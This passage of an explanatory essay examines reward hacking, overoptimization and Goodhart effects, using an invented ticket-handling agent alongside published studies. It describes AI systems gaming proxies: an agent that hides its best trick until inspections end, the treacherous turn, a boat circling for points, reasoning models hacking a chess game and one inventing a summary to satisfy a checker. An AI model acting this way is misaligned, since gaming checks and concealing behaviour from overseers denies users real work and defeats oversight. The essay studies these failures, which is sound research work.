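The theory therefore allows almost any outcome, and which one occurs depends partly on the actual reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of V. Gui and colleagues tested many combinations of tasks and reward models on public collections of answers. Declines at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. But these collections held only 32 answers per prompt. Gui and colleagues also show that a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until *n* is near 100, so a test that finds no decline doesn't rule one out at larger values of *n* than it included.

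### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in language models in 2022. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgements to define V. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels for pairs of answers. Then they optimized language models against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

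Gao and colleagues compared different amounts of optimization using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the optimized model gives. If an agent goes from solving tickets half the time to always solving them, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If it goes from closing tickets unanswered 1% of the time to always doing so, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for 4 samples and about 10 for 60,000. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so they used its square root, *d*, as the measure of distance from the starting model.

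Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed *d*(*a* − *bd*) with best-of-n sampling and *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) with reinforcement learning. They fitted *a* and *b* separately for each method. Roughly, *a* is how fast optimization raises the gold score at first, and *b* is how fast the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero, so its decline is more drawn out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

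Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, and more training data generally helped too, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for larger and smaller language models being optimized. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mostly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal noise could not have made the gold score fall. They also warn against using *d* to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger *d* than best-of-n for the same improvement.

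They found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias provide one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Let M be the number of comparisons between answers used to train the proxy, and K the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the developers allow. In a model with independent, normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in V can be at most about σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}), where σ is the spread of V among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that the gain comes within a constant factor of this limit for a suitable choice of comparisons, proxy and starting model.

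As long as K is smaller than log(pM), a larger budget makes a larger gain possible. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Adding data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain slowly. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the ceiling by only 41%.

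They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without noise in the comparisons, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain they could reach. A straight line in M fitted far worse, but log M without the square root fitted nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% with the square root. So the experiments support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The theory doesn't predict how steeply V falls once an optimizer has gone too far.

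### The support desk under rising pressure

The ticket agent example can illustrate both processes with the same numbers. Suppose the agent now drafts *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest U. In half of its drafts, it answers a few easy tickets and ignores the rest (U = 20, V = 20). In another 49%, it solves the tickets (U = 60, V = 60), and in the remaining 1%, it closes them all unanswered (U = 100, V = −20).

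The agent closes tickets unanswered if at least one of its *n* drafts proposes doing so, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It settles for the easy tickets only if all *n* drafts propose that, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. Otherwise it solves the tickets. The expected V is 80 × 0.99ⁿ − 40 × 0.5ⁿ − 20.

| Drafts (*n*) | Chance of closing unanswered | Expected U | Expected V | Expected V after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
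| 1 | 1% | 40.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 4% | 59.1 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| 16 | 15% | 65.9 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 85.4 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

A few extra drafts help, because the agent is more likely to think of solving the tickets. V peaks at 54.8 with five drafts. After that, extra drafts mainly give the agent more chances to find the rare bad plan, and V falls towards −20 while U keeps rising. This is overoptimization, and it happens without any change to the score.

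For the last column, the designers ban closing tickets unanswered, and that plan's 1% probability shifts to sending a stock reply and closing the ticket (97, −15). With 100 drafts, the ban raises the expected V only from 9.3 to about 12.5, because the stock reply is as likely to come up as the banned plan was and almost as bad. The size of the gain depends on what replaces the banned plan. If the 1% had shifted to solving tickets instead, the expected V would have been 60. Cutting the number of drafts from 100 to five, without a ban, would have raised the expected V from 9.3 to 54.8.

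Overoptimization corresponds to moving down one column of this table, where the proxy stays the same and the pressure changes. The patch loop moves from one column to the next, since each ban creates a new proxy that the agent then optimizes. In the earlier version of the example, the agent chose the best of all its options in every round, which amounts to an extremely large *n*. Its choices changed because the bans changed the score, not because it searched harder.

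The two processes are hard to tell apart when rerouting is delayed. When the agent in that version got its telephone, V fell although the proxy stayed the same, just as it does in overoptimization. Raising *n* has a similar effect to giving the agent a telephone, because it makes available a plan that the agent would otherwise almost never have found. To determine whether this was rerouting, we would have to ask whether the agent would have used one of the banned strategies if it had still been allowed.

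Changing the proxy need not lead to a string of similar failures, either. Developers who use human feedback often collect fresh judgements during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculated what their reinforcement learning curve implies if developers do this *k* times over a total distance *d*. Each stage covers *d*/*k*, and the stages add up to a final gold score of *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*), which is *bd* log *k* higher than if the proxy were never renewed. The calculation assumes that each new proxy is as accurate around the model's current behaviour as the original was around the starting point, which fresh judgements of that behaviour might achieve. Banning one bad plan, by contrast, corrects only that plan's score.

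### Does Goodhart's curse predict a similar failure?

Goodhart's curse gives designers good reason to expect trouble after a patch, because the patched proxy will still have errors and a strong optimizer will tend to find them. But designers can't tell from the curse whether the next failure will look like the last one.

In Smith and Winkler's example, the errors of the three options are independent. Banning the winner leaves the runner-up in first place, with an expected error of zero. With more options, the runner-up would probably be overrated too, but there would be no reason for it to resemble the winner in any other way. Banning options one by one would then be a slow but reasonable way to remove the worst errors.

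The stock reply scores 97 for the same reason that closing tickets unanswered scored 100, so it isn't an independent error of this kind. U counts closed tickets and doesn't measure whether the customer got help. The ban removed one option that scored well because of this flaw, but it left the flaw in place. The designers could have predicted that the agent would turn to stock replies only if they had known which other strategies also did, and which of those the agent was likely to find.

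## Is an optimizer that gets round a patch an adversary?

The ticket agent switched to stock replies because they had become its highest-scoring option. It had no information about who had banned its old trick, or why. A manager who saw both rounds might still feel outwitted. Whether the agent counts as an adversary depends on the definition, and Manheim and Garrabrant give one in their classification of Goodhart effects.

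### Four ways to break a measure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator, meaning whoever wants to achieve a goal, G. The regulator can't act on G directly, so they use a metric, M, and accept only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. G and M correspond to V and U. The four types of Goodhart effect differ in what breaks the link between goal and metric. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four types, illustrates them all with height and basketball.

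| Type | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the metric also selects for noise | The tallest candidate is not the best player |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the metric occur in unusual conditions | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The regulator's own action | Somebody takes up basketball in order to grow taller |
| Adversarial | An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's | Players lie about their height |

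In causal Goodhart, the regulator raises the metric without advancing the goal. The simplest form is metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the metric directly. For example, if a teacher changes pupils' grades, the pupils learn nothing more and the grades become useless as a measure of learning.

The regulator can also intervene on something that lies between the goal and the metric. Suppose customers click a button when their problem is solved, and the click closes the ticket. If the company has software click the button, closed tickets no longer depend on solved problems. Or the regulator may act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. For example, two tests may give similar results partly because both reward test-taking skill. Once a teacher has drilled that skill into everyone, the remaining differences in scores have other causes, and each test is likely to predict the other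 less well.

All of this can happen even if the regulator isn't mistaken. Someone who understands perfectly how wind speed varies can still spoil a forecast by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for the causal type, which is whether the problem disappears when the regulator only chooses among existing cases with a high metric instead of raising the metric.

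Closing tickets unanswered looks like metric manipulation, since it raises the count and changes nothing for the customer. It is a causal case if the ticket agent is merely the company's tool, but may be adversarial if the agent is a party of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in a footnote to the example of the changed grades, which is causal only if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher works for one.

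### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two families. In adversarial misalignment, an agent selects among states of the world knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. They connect this with Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Their model has two equations:

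M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

G_R is the regulator's goal, and M_R is the regulator's metric, which differs from the goal by an error, X. G_A is the agent's goal, and M_A is the metric the agent selects on after seeing which metric the regulator chose.

In an invented example, a supplier wants a company to buy an add-on for its support desks. The company will run a trial in some of its branches and then adopt whatever the branches with the most closed tickets are using. G_R is the number of tickets a branch solves. X is the number it closes for other reasons, minus the average. X is 20 in half of the branches and −20 in the other half, a gap that outweighs any difference in solved tickets. G_A is 1 for a branch with the add-on and −1 for a branch without it, and the add-on is equally common in both halves.

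The company lets the supplier pick the branches for the trial, and the supplier picks those where M_A is 20. These are the lucky branches with the add-on and the unlucky ones without it. Half of the branches in the trial have the add-on, so the trial looks balanced. But every branch at the top of the company's ranking has it, so the company buys the add-on.

Selecting on the supplier's metric achieves nothing until the company makes its own selection. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all states but positively correlated among the states the regulator (here, the company) selects. Strictly, zero correlation over all states requires X to average zero, which their equations don't guarantee. If lucky branches were more common, picking a high M_A would favour the add-on even without the company's selection.

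In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) restates the model and calls the agent's metric "a purely parasitic choice". His real-world example is the energy company Enron. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimization procedure, so the owner of a power plant can move prices by choosing when to close it for maintenance. Enron did this legally, and it worked because the company could plan closures knowing that the market would apply the procedure.

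The other family is the cobra effect. In colonial India, the story goes, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The model is G_A_R = G_A_0 + M_R, where G_A_0 is the agent's goal before the regulator offers the incentive, M_R is the regulator's metric, and G_A_R is the agent's goal afterwards. The agent then finds Y, another cause of the metric that the regulator hadn't noticed or had assumed to be constant. In the story, Y is the number of cobras born in captivity. Unlike the supplier, the breeders don't need to predict anything about the authorities beyond the payment.

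A cobra effect can also be non-causal. In that case, the incentive leads the agent to select harder for the metric, which worsens a regressional or extremal effect without any new cause like Y.

### A neutral optimizer in a sequence of moves

An optimizer seeks only a high U, and any harm to V is a side effect. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse distinguishes this from an evil genie that knows what people want and looks for ways to give them as little of it as possible. The ticket agent sought only a high U. An agent hostile to customers would have started with the full mailbox, which was the worst option for them (V = −60). This agent used the mailbox only when nothing else scored higher, and it turned to solving tickets for the same reason.

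On the other hand, the designers and the agent do seem to take turns. Each ban changes the metric M_R, and therefore the agent's goal, and the agent responds by finding another Y. If the authorities in the cobra story had refused to pay for captive snakes, the breeders might have released their snakes in the garden and caught them again, which would be a nearest unblocked strategy. If we set G_A_0 to zero, because the ticket agent had no goal before the company gave it a score, the patch loop looks like a series of cobra effects, one for each version of the metric.

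But this resemblance requires only that the ticket agent's goal, U, differ from the company's, V, which makes it "an agent with different goals" from the regulator's. If that were enough to make it an adversary, every AI agent with an imperfect proxy would be one, however simple. It seems more natural to say that the regulator is optimizing by means of a training algorithm or a program that picks the best of several drafts. On that view, the resulting Goodhart effect is regressional, extremal or causal.

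Game-theoretic language doesn't settle whether the optimizer is an adversary. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates reward hacking with a failure of incentive compatibility, the property that an agent gains nothing by misreporting. On this view, the designer writes the game and can write a bad one without having an opponent in it, because the result of a game with a single agent is that agent's best policy under the rules. The result is an equilibrium, where each agent's policy has to be a good reply to the others', only when there are several agents.

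*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates three processes. In the first, a fixed procedure picks high-scoring outputs from a fixed generator. In the second, a system adapts repeatedly to an evaluator that stays the same. In the third, co-adaptation, people revise the evaluator in response to the system, which then adapts to the revision. The patch loop is co-adaptation. But co-adaptation requires only that both sides change, and the people writing the patches may be the only ones who know it is happening. The rule can therefore change in response to an optimizer that has no model of the people changing it.

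### From blind search to anticipating the next patch

A search can get round a patch without using any information about who wrote it. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes. In one production system, a prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent.

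Blind search doesn't meet the definition of adversarial misalignment, which requires an agent to know how the regulator will select. It fits the formula for the cobra effect only if the search itself counts as an agent.

A more capable system may model what its evaluator accepts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a stage at which a model treats the judge as separate from the task and open to manipulation. The ticket agent might learn, for example, that the company's automatic quality checker passes any reply that opens with an apology, and then apologize to everybody instead of helping them. Gao and colleagues count active manipulation of the proxy as adversarial Goodhart. They thought the language models they tested in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas for overoptimization might fail once models could.

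The agent is an adversary by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition when it pursues a different goal from the company's and chooses its replies because of how the company will select among them. Knowing what the checker likes isn't enough, since an honest employee may know that too.

A system that anticipates future patches meets the definition most clearly. Suppose the ticket agent has its original five options and no telephone. The designers inspect its work for four rounds, ban any bad trick they see, and then leave it alone for six rounds. An agent that takes the highest score in each round has all four of its tricks banned during the inspections and solves tickets from then on. Over the ten rounds, its U totals 731 and its V totals 255.

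An agent that knows the schedule and maximizes its total score instead lets the designers catch it sending stock replies, merging tickets and using the full mailbox. In round 4 it solves tickets. By then the designers have banned three tricks and seen one honest round. For the remaining six rounds, the agent uses its best trick, closing tickets unanswered, which is still available because the agent had not revealed it. Its total U is 931 and its total V is −145.

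The agent with foresight doesn't aim to harm customers any more than the other agent does. It would solve tickets in every round if that scored highest. An optimizer can therefore be neutral about V, as Yudkowsky says, and still be an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because their definition concerns how the agent deals with the regulator's selection. This agent corrupts the inspection, which the designers were using as a proxy for its later behaviour.

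*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the same explanation for the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is too weak to take over and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough. The goal is for the AI to do what people want forever, and the proxy is that it does so in training. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, adds that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, which makes this type of Goodhart effect especially hard to observe early.

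A neutral search can also produce an adversary. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. A training algorithm that selects for high scores without modeling anyone might therefore select a planner that models its designers very well. Designers who ask whether "the optimizer" is an adversary may need to ask separately about the algorithm and the agent it produced, because the answers may differ.

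Even a blind search requires some of the caution needed against an adversary. Yudkowsky writes in *AI safety mindset* that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but that very powerful optimization produces many of the same failures as an intelligent attacker does in cryptography. He contrasts building a bridge, which takes one design that stays up, with building a secure cipher, which must withstand every attack within the opponent's reach.

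A patch succeeds only if no bad option left to the agent scores higher than the good one, much as a cipher succeeds only if no attack breaks it. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* concludes that designers should avoid having the agent search for harmful strategies at all, rather than let it search and hope it finds nothing. It names nearest unblocked strategies as one of the main obstacles to this.

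### Is "adversarial" a type of failure at all?

Some readers of the taxonomy have doubted that the adversarial cases form a useful category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the category seems too broad and that its definition refers to agents, whereas the definitions of the regressional and extremal types, and perhaps the causal one, refer to statistics. This mix makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap and that together they cover everything. The changed grades show the overlap, since the same act breaks the same link whether or not the teacher is the regulator.

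The post partly retreats from both objections. Goodhart effects seem too varied for any single formalism, so mixed definitions may be the best available. "Adversarial" is a good category, but it needs subdividing. One suggested subdivision covers badly shaped incentives. In the post's example, a program learning to navigate a room kept walking out of bounds because this ended the episode and spared it further penalties. Another covers corrupted information, as when bonuses for high reported earnings led executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae to inflate their accounts. Calling both cases adversarial hides the difference between the program, which deceived nobody and found its strategy by blind search, and the executives, who engaged in manipulation.

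Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, and the other types describe how it happened. Designers can then ask both whether an agent that gets round a patch is an adversary and which mechanism it exploits.

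Some cases are hard to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers a person who gains power and then finds others agreeing with them more often. Those who deceive the powerful person are clearly adversaries, but others may give way in arguments without any hostility, and the post says it is unclear which type of Goodhart effect that is.

### An equilibrium without an opponent

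*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The paper proves a result that may sound as if it requires a contest between designer and agent.

They assume that work has several dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort, which responds to the evaluation. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of these qualities, each with diminishing returns to effort. The true weight of quality *i* is wᵢ, and its weight in the evaluation is rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the partly internalized true objective, drives the agent. A measured quality then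 has an effective weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and an unmeasured one has only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Wang and Huang prove from this that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than would be best, and typically puts in less. The overall result is worse than the agent could have achieved with the same effort.

Suppose the ticket agent has ten hours to divide between speed, correctness and protecting customers' privacy. Each quality has a true weight of 1, each one the company measures also has an evaluation weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. Each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it.

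| What the company measures | Hours on speed | Hours on correctness | Hours on privacy | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.16 |
| Speed and correctness | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.27 |
| All three | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.48 |

Measuring correctness as well as speed works rather like a patch. It raises total quality, but the agent spends even less time on privacy. However, each row is a separate calculation, and the theorem requires neither an adversary nor a patch. The agent divides its effort once, under a fixed evaluation, so the "equilibrium" in the title is one agent's best choice. Wang and Huang begin their paper with the cycle in which developers fix one hack and another appears, but they leave a multi-period model to future work. Their theorem also does not predict that the next failure will resemble the last, because the effective weight of every unmeasured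 quality is the same fraction of its true weight.

This example contradicts their further claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its evaluation weight is lower than its true weight. If the company measures only speed and gives it a weight of 0.8, the agent still spends about 6.2 hours on speed, far more than the ideal 3.3. The agent divides its effort according to how the effective weights compare with one another, and correctness and privacy have lost even more weight than speed.

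The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that evaluation leaves some qualities out. Wang and Huang answer the suggestion that a single overall score could cover everything by saying that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But a single number that weighted every quality correctly would produce no distortion. Wahi notes that a score can perfectly preserve the ranking needed for a particular task. Such a score is hard to build in practice.

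Wang and Huang expect this to get harder as agents gain tools, because any two tools may interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred. They add a fifth assumption, that some fixed share of pairs adds a new dimension of quality, and prove that the share of dimensions covered by the evaluation then falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

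Wang and Huang describe something like an adversary only in their conjectures. They suggest that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by making it better. Measuring more qualities of the work might not help then, because the agent could degrade the evaluation faster than the designers improved it. They have only a partial argument that such a threshold exists. In their account, the agent has the same objective above the threshold as below it, and only its resources have grown.

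## How does it differ from a single case of specification gaming?

Specification gaming is a property of one behaviour under one specification, while the nearest unblocked strategy problem is a claim about what happens over a series of specifications. The ticket agent was already gaming its specification in round 1, when it closed tickets unanswered. Anyone could tell that from the score, the behaviour and what the company wanted. But there was no nearest unblocked strategy in round 1, because the designers hadn't blocked anything yet.

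### The boat that didn't finish the race

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on this score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

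The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

One run like this is enough to show gaming, because the score was high and the boat didn't do what the designers wanted. A bad result without a high score could just be incompetence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on language models playing a small grid version of the boat race, which has a score that the agent sees and a hidden measure of what the designers want. GPT-5-mini averaged about 9 out of a possible 50 or so on the visible score and about 13 out of 45 on the hidden one. Averages that low on both look more like bad play than gaming.

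A good result can mislead too. In another of these environments, the hidden measure rewards agents that don't resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well only because it mistook the tile that switches the agent off for an item to collect.

It would take at least two training runs to observe rerouting. OpenAI's researchers suggested several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players, but their post doesn't describe a repaired score or an agent trained on one. If they had made each lagoon target give points only once and then trained the agent again, the second run could have gone in several ways.

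| What the agent does in the second run | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Circles another group of targets | Rerouting to a nearest unblocked strategy |
| Exploits an unrelated bug for points | Rerouting to a different kind of gaming |
| Keeps circling in the lagoon | A failed patch, without rerouting |
| Finishes the race | A patch that works on the options found so far |

If the agent had done any of the first three things in its first run, that would have been just specification gaming. We can tell them apart only if we know what the designers had blocked.

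Even two runs might not be enough to show that the patch caused the move. Training involves chance, so an agent might have circled the other group of targets the second time without any patch. Researchers would have to train several agents on the old score and several on the new one.

The outcome would also depend on the kind of repair. Krakovna and colleagues blame the boat's behaviour on reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best, but a form called potential-based shaping does not. It assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent for each move by the change in value. If the value is the distance covered along the course, a boat gains points by going forward and loses the same number by going back, so a full circle earns nothing (ignoring any discount on later rewards). Combined with a reward for finishing, this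 would remove the incentive to circle anywhere on the course, whereas banning the boat from the lagoon would remove it only there.

### Can a patch end gaming for good?

The speaker in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, also began with the boat and said that people know reward hacking when they see it but find it hard to define formally. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

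Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J_U(π) be the total proxy reward that policy π can expect to earn, and J_V(π) the total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable, which means that raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

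Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Patching the proxy to count the bedroom as well makes it unhackable in this example, even though it still omits the kitchen, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is at least as good for the owner.

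But this robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. Suppose it could also decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, and only on one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 from the patched proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0. The owner gets 0.1 from the first policy and 1 from the second, so the proxy is hackable again.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem in environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current step. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them values every policy equally.

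This is because each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so for a given reward function it increases most steeply in the same direction everywhere. Unless the two reward functions share that direction, or one gives the same expected reward for every policy, some change in policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

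The argument works in any small region of policies with room to move in every direction. It therefore still applies if designers consider only policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, which choose one particular action in each state at least, say, 99% of the time.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, are different. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take some action, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, and designers who can't write down V may have no way to recognize it.

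The support desk illustrates both results. Suppose the designers set the score of all four banned tricks to zero and keep the 60 points for solving tickets. The new score is unhackable over the agent's original five strategies, because solving tickets comes first on both U and V, and the tricks tie on U. The patches have therefore ended gaming permanently, provided the agent has no other strategies.

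The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can mix strategies. It could solve one ticket in ten and send the other customers to the full mailbox, which gives a U of 6 and a V of −48. Merging all the tickets gives a U of 0 and a V of −10, so the mixture scores higher but is worse. The guarantee also fails if the agent gets a telephone, as it did in round 6.

Only the telephone changes what a perfect optimizer would do. An agent that can mix its original strategies still scores highest by solving every ticket. Both scores are hackable under the definition because it applies to every pair of policies, including pairs in which neither is the best.

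The theorem implies that when an agent can choose any stochastic policy, a patch can't make every increase in a useful score safe unless the patched score ranks all policies exactly as V does. It doesn't prove that every patch fails, or that the next failure will resemble the last.

### What the definition leaves out

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

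Whether a score counts as hackable doesn't depend on how likely an optimizer is to find a given policy. A robot that is learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change instead, which would earn a low dishwashing score and do a lot of good. If that policy exists, the score is hackable, but this isn't a concern because the robot is extremely unlikely to find it. A simple policy that scores low but has good results is more worrying. The robot might learn it early in training, which would lead its designers to trust the score, and then abandon it for a policy that scores higher but has worse results.

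The definition also ignores the size of the loss. A proxy counts as hackable whether it ranks two almost equally good policies in the wrong order or ranks a disastrous policy above a good one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions could count only losses above some threshold, or weight each loss by the chance that an optimizer encounters it.

An anecdote from Dharna and colleagues about the dungeon game NetHack shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Researchers wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who is on one of levels 4 to 9. Earlier methods had often failed, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers found that it spent its time on the first level hunting a monster called the yellow mold. Eating the mold caused hallucinations, in which every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. When one next to the agent happened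 to look like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete.

Earlier agents in the same environment had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more thoroughly, helped by rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The score had been flawed all along. Earlier agents had failed without exploiting the flaw, but that was not evidence that the score was sound.

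### Exploiting a reward and gaming a prompt

The boat learned to circle because it was rewarded for circling during training. In many recent examples, a language model that has finished training cheats on a task someone gives it in words. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats these as two meanings of "reward hacking" and calls the first misspecified-reward exploitation and the second task gaming.

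In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns a high training reward through a strategy that its developers would rather not have rewarded. Nobody can diagnose this from the model's behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward the developers used. In task gaming, the proxy is a measure the model knows about, such as a set of software tests, that stands in for what the user wants. The developers need not have trained the model on that measure.

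The two often coincide. If training rewards a model for writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, the model may do the same for users. But *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives examples of each without the other. A chatbot may learn to flatter people or overuse a word like "genuinely" because its reward model overrates these habits, and neither involves cheating on a user's task. Researchers have also produced task gaming without a flawed reward, by training models on documents about reward hacking, and even in training that labelled every outcome correctly. The essay also speculates that sound training might make a model so persistent that it cheats when a task is too hard.

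Readers can easily confuse gaming a task with gaming a training reward. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers instructed language models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. According to the essay, the study introduces specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards but then demonstrates task gaming, without examining the models' training. The results are sound evidence that the models cheat at chess in these conditions, but not that a flawed reward taught them to.

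METR, which evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. It notes that models aren't rewarded for their scores on its evaluations, but takes their cheating as evidence that they learned to cheat in training. The essay's author replied that this explanation is plausible but not the only one.

### How often do deployed models game their tasks?

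*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* measures specification gaming in eight settings, using models that were mostly new in 2025. In one setting, the model has to summarize three articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can read the program that will check its work. That program requires three answers of 200 to 500 characters and doesn't check their content. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

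Every leading model in the study gamed its specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming became more frequent in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase across models was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings.

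Reasoning for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

The increase in specification gaming after reinforcement learning could come from flawed rewards. Much of the training involved coding problems, which fits the large increase in coding settings. But the earlier models also had more trouble making progress in complicated settings, so they could have gamed less because they didn't get far enough to do it. The researchers had no access to the leading companies' training data, so they couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

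### Two meanings of "patch"

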